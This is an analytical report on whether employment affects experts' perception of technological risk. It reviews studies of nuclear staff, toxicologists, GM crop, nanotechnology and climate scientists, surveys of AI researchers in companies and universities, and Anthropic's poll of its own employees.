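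Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995), in *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*, looked at why employees of such a plant differ from one another. Their sample also had 428 people, almost certainly the same people as in the other article. Organizational commitment is an employee's attachment to the organization, including acceptance of its goals and values. Both commitment and perceived nuclear risk were most closely related to what employees thought of top management. Employees who trusted top managers and were satisfied with them saw the plant as safer and accepted the organization's goals more fully.

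This correlation fits the trust explanation well, since all these people shared an employer and many of the same facts, but it also fits other explanations. A worker who has seen managers ignore a faulty valve would distrust them because the plant is dangerous, so risk would affect trust rather than the other way round. A worker who enjoys her job might answer every question favorably, whether it is about managers, goals or reactors. The employees also filled in the questionnaire at work, so anyone who worried that managers might see the answers had reason to praise the managers and call the plant safe. This expression effect would have produced the same correlation.

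Socialization could explain the link between commitment and low perceived risk, if people come to accept the organization's goals and see less risk the longer they are in the job. Selection and attrition could also explain it, and researchers cannot distinguish among the three with a single questionnaire.

Even a strong correlation within a plant would not prove that trust explains the gap between staff and the public. Trust could also explain the gap without a correlation appearing, because if nearly every employee trusted management, trust would vary too little within the plant to reveal one. The Swedish psychologist Sjöberg had a similar problem measuring knowledge of AIDS. The Swedes he questioned knew the basic facts so well that he could hardly construct a knowledge score that varied among them.

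Some research suggests that responsibility sets employees apart. On this view, experts generally see about as much risk as the public does, but drastically less in hazards they are responsible for managing. People in charge of a hazard have some control over it, which may make it feel smaller, and calling it dangerous would mean criticizing their own work. However, responsibility can't fully explain experts' lower ratings. The scientists in Colorado and New Mexico saw less risk in nuclear waste than the public did, and they included many biologists and medical researchers who would have had no part in managing it.

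### How large a gap trust would predict

If trust causes lower perceived risk, the size of the resulting gap depends on the strength of the link and on how much more employees trust the operator. Take the typical correlation of −0.3, and suppose that employees are 0.8 standard deviations higher in trust than outside experts. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the 1990 survey gives a sense of its size. For scientists' trust in nuclear plants, 0.8 standard deviations is 1.7 points out of 10, the same as the difference between business people and Sierra Club members. The predicted gap in perceived risk is:

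$$0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If a general attitude to the technology drives both trust and perceived risk, the predicted gap in perceived risk depends on why employees have more trust. Suppose this attitude correlates 0.5 with trust and −0.6 with perceived risk, as in the example about acceptance. If employees have more trust only because they know the managers personally, and their attitude to the technology is the same as everyone else's, there will be no gap. If they have more trust because the company attracts enthusiasts, their attitude must be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 standard deviations more favorable, and the gap will be 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 standard deviations.

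| What is true | Gap in perceived risk | Gap between people with equal trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust lowers perceived risk | 0.24 lower for employees | None |
| Attitude drives both, and employees are enthusiasts | 0.96 lower for employees | 0.72 lower for employees |
| Attitude drives both, and employees merely know the managers | None | 0.24 higher for employees |

The last column gives the gap in perceived risk between employees and outsiders with equal trust. The trust explanation predicts that this gap will disappear, provided the survey measures trust well. When the company attracts enthusiasts, comparing people with equal trust narrows the gap from 0.96 to 0.72, although trust has no effect on anybody's perceived risk. A researcher might therefore wrongly attribute a quarter of the gap to trust.

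Published coefficients give very different predictions. With the coefficient of 0.153 that Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found among scientists, the same difference in trust predicts a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations. That is about 0.11 points on their five-point scale, if ratings of waste varied as much as ratings of nuclear energy did. The Nevada coefficient of −0.82 predicts a gap of 0.66 standard deviations, before allowing for noise in the answers. The scientists rated nuclear waste in general, whereas the Nevadans rated one operator's project, so trust could make employees noticeably calmer about their own company's plant while barely changing how they rate the technology.

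## Other technologies and the question of cause, 2001 to 2023

In a 2001 review of nine studies, Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public does. They also questioned whether the two groups judge risks differently at all. The studies included the survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico and two of the toxicology studies, so Rowe and Wright's objections are directly relevant to the evidence for an affiliation effect.

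The best-known of the nine was the study in which experts' ratings of 30 activities closely followed yearly deaths, but it had only 15 experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, doubted that they could have had real expertise in hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The original researchers also never told the lay groups that their ratings would be compared with death rates. These experts rated 26 of the 30 activities as riskier than the lay groups did, whereas most later studies found experts less worried than the public.

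Rowe and Wright's other main complaint was that experts differ from the public in ways unrelated to expertise. Fromm (2005) notes in *Risk Denial and Neglect* that the expert samples often consisted of well-educated white men, and that those characteristics are themselves related to risk ratings.

Some of these objections are weaker when both groups are scientists with similar degrees, though the groups can still differ in sex and field. Small samples remain a problem, and many of the scientists in Colorado and New Mexico rated a hazard outside their own field.

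Comparisons between employers also rarely check risk estimates against outcomes, so the complaint about accuracy applies fully to them. Wright and colleagues argue that expertise improves risk judgments only when people can learn from the results. American weather forecasters give good probabilities because they soon find out whether it rained. Life insurance underwriters may wait 20 years to learn that they misjudged an applicant, and their firms train them by checking how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues.

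A trainee underwriter can therefore become very good at agreeing with her seniors without becoming more accurate. The same could happen at a nuclear company, where serious accidents are so rare that staff may get no feedback on their estimates. Without feedback to correct them, two companies could socialize their staff into quite different views of the same hazard. This socialization would not always lower perceived risk, because cautious seniors would pass on their caution in the same way.

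### Responsibility for the hazard

In *Risk communication between experts and the public*, Sjöberg defended the responsibility explanation for experts' lower ratings and argued that the factors behind experts' ratings are otherwise similar to those behind the public's. SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, paid for the research on waste sites that he discusses there.

In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, Sjöberg (1996) reported that Swedish nuclear waste experts rated non-nuclear risks at the same level as the public did, including radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. If the experts had been calm about danger in general, or about radiation in general, those ratings should have been lower than the public's too.

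But knowledge could produce the same pattern. *Radiation risk perception* compared 332 experts with 1,020 lay people. The experts saw less risk in nuclear waste and nuclear accidents, but more in medical X-rays and natural radiation. Most people get far more radiation from scans and natural sources than from nuclear plants, so someone who simply knew the doses would answer this way. To show that responsibility matters, researchers would have to compare people who manage a hazard with people who understand it equally well but don't manage it.

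One aviation study came closer to identifying the cause by comparing experts with novices from a similar background. According to Fromm, the experts gave lower ratings than the novices for just over a third of the risks. Most of the risks showed no such difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts play down the risks of their field as a whole.

Fromm also describes research on control, in which people judged themselves less likely to get hurt in a car when they were driving than when they were passengers. Among three groups who face physical danger, skydivers underestimated their own risk compared with other people's, firefighters were realistic, and soldiers were pessimistic. The skydivers had chosen their own risk, while firefighters and soldiers depended on colleagues, and one careless member could endanger the rest. An employer's effect on perceived risk may therefore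 depend on who suffers if employees misjudge the risk.

### Genetically modified crops

Researchers studying attitudes to genetically modified (GM) crops could examine employer, funding and field together. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists from universities, industry and elsewhere. The sample was not random, because they found the scientists by contacting universities, research institutes and companies.

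Each scientist sorted 36 statements from strong disagreement (−5) to strong agreement (+5), following a fixed pattern with one statement at each extreme and most near the middle. Kvakkestad and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups people whose answers are similar, and found two main perspectives. Of the 56 scientists they analyzed further, 31 emphasized that ecosystems are too complex to predict the effects of GM crops. The other 25 emphasized that the crops are useful and pose no special risks.

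The two groups mostly cared about different things and did not directly contradict each other. For example, those who thought GM crops useful were roughly neutral on whether complex ecosystems make the risks unpredictable. This method measures which considerations a scientist puts first, and someone who puts uncertainty first may still think the likely damage is small. But the groups also differed in their overall attitude to GM crops, averaging 2.7 and 4.7 on a separate question with a scale where 5 was positive.

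All 11 scientists at GM companies held the favorable view, compared with 14 of the 35 at universities (40%). That looks like a huge affiliation effect, but 12 of the university scientists were ecologists, none of whom held the favorable view, and the companies' scientists included no ecologists. Looking only at molecular biologists and people in closely related fields gives a fairer comparison:

| Employer and funding of molecular biologists | Effects are unpredictable | Useful, with no special risks |
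|---|---|---|
| Independent foundation, public funding | 4 | 0 |
| University, public funding only | 3 | 7 |
| University, some GM industry funding | 1 | 5 |
| GM company | 0 | 10 |

In this group, 75% of university scientists and 100% of company scientists held the favorable view, a gap of 25 points compared with the original 60. If employer made no difference, the four scientists who disagreed would all be from universities by chance about one time in eight. A real difference of 25 points would be substantial, but 26 people are too few to establish it.

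Kvakkestad and colleagues put more weight on funding. Among molecular biologists, 15 of the 16 with industry funding held the favorable view, compared with 7 of the 14 without it, a statistically significant difference. But the first group includes everyone at the companies, and the second includes everyone at the foundation. Within universities, 5 of 6 scientists with industry funding held the favorable view, compared with 7 of 10 without it. With so few scientists, that difference is much too small to suggest that a grant changes a scientist's opinion.

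The foundation's molecular biologists stand out more than the companies' do. All four thought the effects were unpredictable, while three-quarters of university molecular biologists held the favorable view. The foundation was set up to do research independent of both industry and university priorities, which might attract skeptics or encourage skepticism. All four also studied risks professionally. An organization set up to be independent can evidently have as uniform an outlook as a company. A survey that treated the foundation's staff as neutral would therefore exaggerate how much industry scientists differ from other experts.

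The conventional plant breeders are another reason not to treat industry as a single group. All four who worked for a plant breeding company thought the effects of GM crops were unpredictable, while both who worked at universities held the favorable view. The company did not sell GM crops. It had only recently become private, and its scientists still thought of themselves as public employees. If commercial interest influenced anyone here, it was an interest in one product rather than in industry generally, but a sample of six is too small to establish this.

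Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledged that recruitment, socialization or both could explain their results. They still recommended that governments consider reducing industry's dominance of GM crop research. Doing so could be sensible even if recruitment alone explains the results, because it would change which kinds of scientist do the research. But it would change individual scientists' beliefs only if funding or employment had influenced them.

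### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which uses materials built at a scale of a few billionths of a meter, raised the same question about field more clearly. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists, and none said they were particularly worried about the risks. Several were frustrated that the public saw the technology as new and therefore risky, because these scientists had been doing such work for years.

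Powell also interviewed scientists who study the health and environmental effects of these materials. Most of them worried that nanomaterials might pose new and possibly substantial risks. Powell called these scientists "downstream" and the scientists who develop the materials "upstream". Since she did these interviews at a single research university, the employer cannot explain the difference between the two groups. It could reflect their training, or the toxicologists' daily work of looking for harm.

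The same difference in field could explain the gap in *Scientists versus regulators*, an online survey of 404 experts in the United States and Canada. Scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials saw the least risk, and those responsible for assessing and regulating the risks saw the most. Experts also saw more risk if they thought the dangers were new, preferred precautionary regulation, or saw more risk in technology generally.

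The regulators' answers fit poorly with Sjöberg's argument, because regulators are also responsible for managing a hazard. What a person will be blamed for may matter, since a regulator who calls a product safe is blamed if it later hurts someone.

Other surveys suggest that specialists' views of a technology depend more on their field than on their job. Among specialists who described their own background and role in nanotechnology, views of the technology did not differ by role. Physicists and chemists thought mainly of opportunities, while toxicologists and life scientists thought of both benefits and risks.

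*Perceptions of Risk from Nanotechnologies and Trust in Stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the Australian public and people who worked with nanotechnology in universities, business and government. The public saw significantly more risk than the other groups. All groups thought nanotechnology riskier in food, cosmetics and sunscreens than in other products. People more familiar with the technology saw less risk, which could be because they had learned that it was safe or because enthusiasts had read more about it.

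Scientists sometimes worry more than the public does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* describes a 2007 comparison of 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers with 1,015 American adults, in which the scientists worried more about unknown effects on health and the environment. Just over 30% of the scientists were concerned about human health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% of the scientists were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15%. This fits Powell's interviews better than it first appears to, since more than two-thirds of the scientists did not share the concern about health. People also seldom worry about something they have barely heard of, and the public had heard little about nanotechnology by 2007.

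### Engineers and geoscientists in Alberta

In Alberta, the center of Canada's oil industry, engineers and geoscientists belong to a professional association regardless of their employer. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) analyzed survey answers in which 1,077 members explained their views on climate change. They grouped the answers into "frames", or ways of defining a problem and what to do about it.

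The most common frame, held by 36%, was that people were changing the climate and that the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to cut emissions, deserved support. Another 24% thought natural changes outweighed human influence. A further 17% were fatalists who doubted that anyone could do much, 10% stressed the economic damage that regulation would cause, and 5% wanted regulation but were unsure of the science. The rest did not fit any of these frames.

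Views that played down human influence or opposed regulation were more common among senior people and in the oil and gas industry. Feynman found a similar pattern at NASA, where managers were more optimistic than engineers. This suggests that seniority may matter as well as employer. But senior engineers in Alberta were also older and more often men, which could explain some of the difference.

Some newspapers and websites took the percentages as evidence that most scientists doubted human-caused warming. Lefsrud and Meyer objected that their study was about how people argue, and that its respondents were not a representative sample even of the association's tens of thousands of members. People with strong views were probably more likely to respond. Few members did climate research, so the study mostly shows how professionals judge a hazard outside their expertise when their industry has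 a lot at stake.

A frame also combines several judgments. An oil company engineer may accept that emissions warm the planet and still oppose a particular treaty because of its cost. Her employer's interests might then affect her view of the policy without affecting her view of the danger. Similarly, the nuclear scientists' choice of safety standard differed from their judgment of the science.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists calculated

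ExxonMobil's records provide the strongest counterexample to the idea that industry scientists underestimate the dangers of their employer's product. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared temperature projections from the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers, dated between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed.

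Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, the same as the average of independent projections by academic and government scientists. If working for an oil company had led the company's scientists to halve their estimates, the difference would have been obvious. They also dismissed the possibility of a coming ice age and correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000.

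ExxonMobil told the public something different from what its scientists wrote. In 1997, Lee Raymond, then Exxon's chief executive, said in a speech in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*, a 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes, compared what the company had written for different audiences. It found that 83% of its scientists' peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of its "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in The New York Times, did so, and 81% expressed doubt. The company has rejected the conclusion that it knew about climate change and misled people.

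The scientists did not hide their results, so this is different from an expression effect among them. They published many of the results in journals that anyone in the field could read. The difference was between the scientists and the people who spoke for the company, who may have disbelieved their own statements or sincerely distrusted the projections, as NASA's managers seem to have distrusted their engineers' figures. Either way, a reader would have been right to discount the company's advertisements but wrong to discount its scientists' calculations to the same degree.

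The ExxonMobil projections are limited evidence about perceived risk, because a scientist who calculated warming of 0.20°C per decade could have thought it harmless. Some of the projections in the company's documents also came from outside scientists, which partly explains their agreement with independent research. Climate physics also leaves much less room for judgment than a toxicologist has in deciding what a rat's tumor means for people, and toxicology is where researchers have most often found differences between scientists with different employers. The ExxonMobil record makes it less plausible that industry scientists distort every technical estimate, but it does not rule out that employers influence their answers to questions that require more judgment.

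### Selection against socialization

None of these studies surveyed the same people before and after they joined an employer, and no published study of any hazardous technology appears to have done so. The best available evidence comes from experiments that assign people to a side for a few hours or days.

The randomized experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists is the closest in subject. The largest difference it found between prosecution and defense experts was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than 80% of defense experts would.

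The experts used two scoring systems. One is based mostly on facts such as an offender's age and past convictions, and the other relies on judgments of traits such as lack of remorse. The side that hired the experts affected scores on the second system more than on the first. An employer's influence on scientists may likewise be greatest where evidence leaves room for interpretation, which fits the contrast between the climate projections and the toxicologists' opinions.

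The effect can be compared with the gaps between toxicologists if we assume that agreement with the statement about cancer in animals reflects a strength of belief that follows a bell curve. The American gap of 22% to 49% then equals about 0.75 standard deviations, the Canadian gap about 0.4 and the British gap about 0.25. Being hired by one side can thus produce a difference as large as any of these, even without selection. This shows only what is possible, because lawyers hire experts to help win a case, while a chemical company does not usually give its toxicologists such an explicit side to take.

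A bargaining experiment helps show how taking a side changes a judgment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. The riders' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the drivers' when people learned their roles before reading the file, and about $6,900 more when they learned them afterward. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 28% in the first group and 6% in the second.

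Since the predictions were private and participants were paid for accuracy, most of them probably believed what they wrote. The timing suggests that a role affects how people read evidence more than it changes conclusions they have already reached. If the same is true of scientists, an employer would have more influence over a new graduate hired to test a chemical than over a professor who moves to industry with an opinion formed over 20 years of studying it. Nobody has tested this with scientists, and a role that lasts an hour is weak evidence about the effects of a career.

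A direct test would not need to be very large. Researchers could question students near the end of their training and again three years later, then compare how much the views of those who joined the industry had changed with how much everyone else's had. Suppose the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7 among people with the same kind of job. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra change of 0.25 standard deviations at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

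$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2(1-0.7)}{0.25^2}\approx 150$$

A third round could detect attrition if the researchers kept questioning people who left the industry. To find 150 future industry scientists, they would probably have to start with many more students, since most would take other jobs and some would stop replying.

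## AI researchers in companies and universities, 2019 to 2025

AI researchers at American universities have less confidence in AI companies than those who work for companies do. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Of those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

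This 21-point gap resembles the ones among toxicologists and among nuclear scientists, but the question was about trust in operators, and people can distrust operators without thinking AI is likely to cause harm. University experts had no more confidence in companies than the American public did (59% of the public had little or none). Yet 55% of the university experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The scientists in Colorado and New Mexico had also distrusted operators while being relatively calm about the hazard.

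One question in the survey, about how likely AI is to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, came closer to measuring perceived risk. Among the experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely and 46% thought it unlikely. The report gives these answers for the experts as a whole, not by employer. "Major harm" is vague enough to cover both a series of fatal car crashes and human extinction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers measured perceived risk more directly because respondents had to give a probability.

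### Employer and sex compared

On the questions about AI itself, experts at universities and companies differed much less than they did about companies.

| Share of experts who | Universities | Companies | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the US | 55% | 63% | 63% | 36% |
| Expect a negative effect on the US | 17% | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 53% | 30% |
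| Are more concerned than excited | 15% | 12% | 11% | 24% |
| Think AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 16% | 11% | 12% | 23% |
| Think AI's designers take women's views into account well | 42% | 52% | 50% | 27% |

The shares of men and women who expected a positive effect differed by 27 percentage points, more than three times the gap between employers. The gap between men and women was also larger than the gap between employers on every other question in the table.

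The percentages in the report imply about 670 experts at universities and 210 at companies. With groups of that size, and answers that split roughly in half, the smallest significant gap at the usual 5% level is about:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{670}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{210}}\approx 0.08$$

The 21-point gap in confidence is far larger than chance would be likely to produce. The gaps by employer on a positive effect and on excitement are only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The gap on a negative effect is clearer, because fewer people gave that answer and a difference of about 5 points would have been enough. The 3-point gap in the share who were more concerned than excited could easily be due to chance.

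If these answers reflect underlying attitudes that follow a bell curve, company and university researchers differed by about 0.5 standard deviations in their confidence in companies, but by only 0.2 on whether AI's effect would be positive. On the same scale, the gap in confidence falls between the British and American gaps among toxicologists. At the typical correlation of −0.3 between trust and perceived risk, a trust gap of 0.5 would predict a risk gap of about 0.16, so the small difference in views of AI is roughly as expected.

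Sex is unlikely to explain the full 8-point gap between employers, because nearly every woman in the survey would have to have worked at a university. Women made up 21% of the experts, but the report doesn't give their share at each kind of employer. If they were 23% of the university group and 15% of the company group, a 27-point difference between men and women would produce a gap of only 2 points. Age is an even less likely explanation, since 57% of experts under 30 expected a positive effect and so did 54% of those aged 45 or over.

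Fewer experts at companies (48%) than at universities (56%) also lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center described the two groups' views of government as similar, and the difference is about as small as the survey could detect. If it is real, people at companies may be a little more trusting of institutions in general. That would account for perhaps 8 points of the 21-point gap, and the other 13 would concern companies in particular.

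*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that even at companies, two in five experts lacked confidence in the industry. One said that companies have a great deal of responsibility but don't give it enough weight when deciding what to build and how fast to release it.

### Who answered in 2024

There is no register of AI experts, so McClain and colleagues built a list of 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. They found email addresses for 95% of the people on the list and offered a $25 gift card, but only 12% of the list completed the survey. The surveys of nuclear scientists had response rates about five times as high. Without reliable figures on AI experts as a whole, McClain and colleagues couldn't weight the answers to correct for groups that replied less often. They note that the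 results represent only the people who responded.

A response rate this low could in principle create the whole gap. Suppose half of the experts in both sectors really lacked confidence in companies, and 12% of each sector replied. To get the published result, 14.4% of the doubters and 9.6% of the others at universities would have to reply, compared with 9.4% of the doubters and 14.6% of the others at companies. That could happen, since an employee with doubts about the industry may prefer not to discuss them with a pollster. But it would require two sizable biases in opposite directions, and there is no direct evidence of either.

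I would worry more about the conferences, which brought in different kinds of people from each sector.

 

Several of the events were academic meetings, including NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, where the researchers took names from published papers. Others were trade events, such as the AI Summit New York. For events without published papers, the researchers used the list of speakers. A company that sends someone to speak at a trade event usually wants to promote a product, so the company group may contain more executives and salespeople than a random sample of industry researchers would, as Cohen and Lichter's nuclear industry group did.

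The university group may lean the other way. The list included conferences on fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, whose participants often study the harm that companies' systems do. Ecologists had a similar effect in the Scandinavian survey on genetically modified crops. Comparing researchers within one field, such as machine learning, would show how much of the 21 points is due to employer and how much to field.

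Selection by opinion is harder to remove. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Eileen Yam of the polling organization said that the experts worked in the field they were judging. The interviewer suggested that people who expected AI to do harm might not enter it, and Yam added, "Maybe they wouldn't still be there." They were discussing why experts are more optimistic than the public, but selection and attrition could also make opinions differ between researchers in companies and those in universities.

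The sample included about 400 students (40% of the total), most of whom probably counted as university staff because they do paid research there. Many will go on to work for companies, so surveying them again a few years later could provide the missing test of selection against socialization. That test would need about 150 future industry scientists, which the second survey could reach if 40% of the students joined companies.

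### The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

An earlier survey found no sign that industry researchers trusted AI companies more. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Respondents rated how much they would trust an organization to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI. Each person rated five randomly chosen organizations, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

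| Average trust (number of answers) | Academic researchers | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.55 (92) | 1.21 (19) |
| DeepMind | 1.41 (68) | 1.39 (30) |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (89) | 1.54 (32) |
| Google | 1.40 (97) | 1.25 (37) |
| Apple | 1.18 (82) | 0.87 (38) |
| Amazon | 0.92 (81) | 0.63 (27) |
| Facebook | 0.56 (80) | 0.74 (29) |

Industry researchers gave five of the seven companies lower ratings than academics did. Their average across all seven was 1.09, compared with 1.20 for academics, a difference that is not quite significant. The groups are too small to say much about any one company. OpenAI, for example, received only 19 ratings from industry researchers, so the gap would have had to be about 0.4 points to be significant. Across all the organizations in the survey, including governments and international bodies, Zhang and colleagues detected no relationship between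 workplace and trust after controlling for sex and country.

Small samples don't fully explain the conflict with the 2024 result. If the gap were as large as in 2024, industry researchers would be about 0.4 points above academics on this scale, and the combined ratings of the seven companies are precise enough to make that very unlikely.

One possible reason is that respondents to the two surveys had different companies in mind. A Google researcher who rates Apple, Amazon and OpenAI is mostly judging rivals. When a survey asks the same person about "U.S. companies" in general, she may think first of her own. If people trust their own employer but not its competitors, industry researchers would look trusting in 2024 and no different from academics in 2019. Researchers could check this by asking employees about their own company and its rivals separately. Opinion may also have changed over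 five years, and the 2019 sample had no trade-event speakers or specialists recruited from ethics conferences.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems over the next ten years, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Academics averaged 2.36 (111 people) and industry researchers 2.38 (51) on making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The averages were 2.57 (135) and 2.53 (51) for preventing critical failures such as a regional power outage. The clearest difference was on data privacy, where industry researchers averaged 2.71 and academics 2.50. A high rating does not necessarily mean that a researcher thought the problem was likely.

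As in 2024, sex predicted the answers better than employer did. Men rated the problems about 0.28 points less important than other respondents did, while workplace made no detectable difference. Men also gave AI safety research a lower priority, and workplace again had no clear effect. Overall, 68% wanted safety research to have more priority than it had at the time, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, though the two surveys defined safety research differently.

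The 2019 survey has rare evidence on whether researchers expect to leave or speak out when they disagree with an employer. Company and university researchers were about equally opposed to research on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 306 people who answered questions about such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on them. A quarter said they would criticize the decision publicly, and the same share said they would do so anonymously. If fear of the employer kept people quiet, more of them should have preferred anonymity. But the questions were hypothetical, and it is easier to say you would resign than to do it. The one real precedent was in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon project, and Google then decided not to renew the contract.

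The 2019 trust ratings are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI, the most trusted company on the list, was a nonprofit until March of that year, when it became a hybrid of nonprofit and for-profit. The 2024 survey replaces those ratings as a measure of how much American researchers trust AI companies in general, but it didn't cover individual companies, and its answers were more than two years old by December 2026.

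### Why "industry" does not mean frontier labs

Neither survey can show what employees of frontier labs think, because both put them in a much larger category. The events on the 2024 list included meetings on AI in finance, AI hardware and language software for healthcare. A bank's head of data science, a chip designer and an engineer at Anthropic would all have counted as working for a "private company or business".

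The industry figure is weak evidence of opinion inside frontier labs. Suppose 10% of the company experts, about 21 people, worked at these labs. To produce the published 39%, the share of other company experts who lacked confidence in AI companies would have to be 32% if all the lab employees lacked it and 43% if none did. Both shares are plausible, so the 39% is compatible with any level of confidence inside the labs. The number of lab employees in the survey is unknown and could be smaller than 21.

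The other firms also differ from frontier labs in ways that matter for most explanations of an affiliation effect. Staff at a bank that buys an AI model have no inside knowledge of how the developer tests it. They may gain if the model works well, but they lose little if the public comes to distrust the developer, and the bank can change suppliers. People at a lab have seen unreleased models and often own shares in the company. Some joined because they thought advanced AI was dangerous, a motive that is probably less common among bank staff. Lab employees could therefore see either more or less risk than the industry average. Similarly, conventional plant breeders in Scandinavia did not share the GM companies' outlook.

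Some researchers also fit more than one category. An OpenAI researcher in 2024 could reasonably have described her employer as a private company or as a nonprofit. If she chose "nonprofit", she was left out of the comparison, because only 4% of the experts chose it, too few for Pew Research Center to report separately. The 2024 survey classified people by their primary job, so it would usually have counted a professor who also worked part-time at a company as an academic. Zhang and colleagues looked up each person's workplace online and could count such a professor in both groups, which would tend to make the groups look more alike.

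A survey of frontier labs would have to name the companies, ask separately about the technology and the employer, and keep people on small teams from being identified. The last requirement is hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues withheld their full data because there are so few leading AI researchers that a reader could work out who gave which answers, and a single lab has far fewer.

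## Employees of frontier AI labs, 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a survey of risk perception among employees across frontier AI labs by December 2026. The available evidence consists of one company's poll of its own staff, a statement with more than a thousand signatures, and public remarks by individual employees. Older studies of scientists and engineers at least suggest what to look for in this evidence.

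### What the older studies predict

Employees probably see less operator risk in their own lab than outside experts do and trust its managers more. Staff at the Finnish nuclear plant rated nuclear plants as safer than the public did, and those who trusted top management saw the least danger. McClain and colleagues found that researchers at companies have more confidence in the AI industry than academics do, but their survey did not separate frontier labs from other firms.

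There is no clear prediction for technology risk. Industry toxicologists tended to see less danger in chemicals than academics did, but some AI labs, unlike chemical companies, have come close to recruiting people for their fear of the technology. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. This selection should raise perceived technology risk inside the company.

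The effect should fade as a company grows. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, and most of them can't have been early hires. Suppose the first 500 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, and the next 4,500 put it at 8%. The company's average is then:

$$\frac{500\times 20+4{,}500\times 8}{5{,}000}=9.2$$

Surveys of the company early and late in the period would show the average risk estimate falling from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Someone comparing the two surveys might wrongly conclude that working there had made people complacent.

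### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic has polled its employees about the future of AI, though not about its dangers. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 American adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
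|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they now do at work | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The questions about people's own work went only to adults with jobs, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

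A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method in more detail. Anthropic polled staff in all departments internally from August 9 to 12. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff did not have that option but could skip a question. If the same range applies to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% of the public reported as expecting one were only 31% to 34% of everyone asked. When Morning Consult asked a new sample in September, the reported figure had risen to 44%.

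The 52-point gap compares specialists with the general public, so it is not an affiliation effect in the sense used for toxicologists. Anthropic's employees probably also differ from other Americans in age, education and income. AI researchers at universities might have answered much as the staff did. Respondents amount to only about a quarter of the company's November headcount, and employees who are excited about AI may have been more willing to answer.

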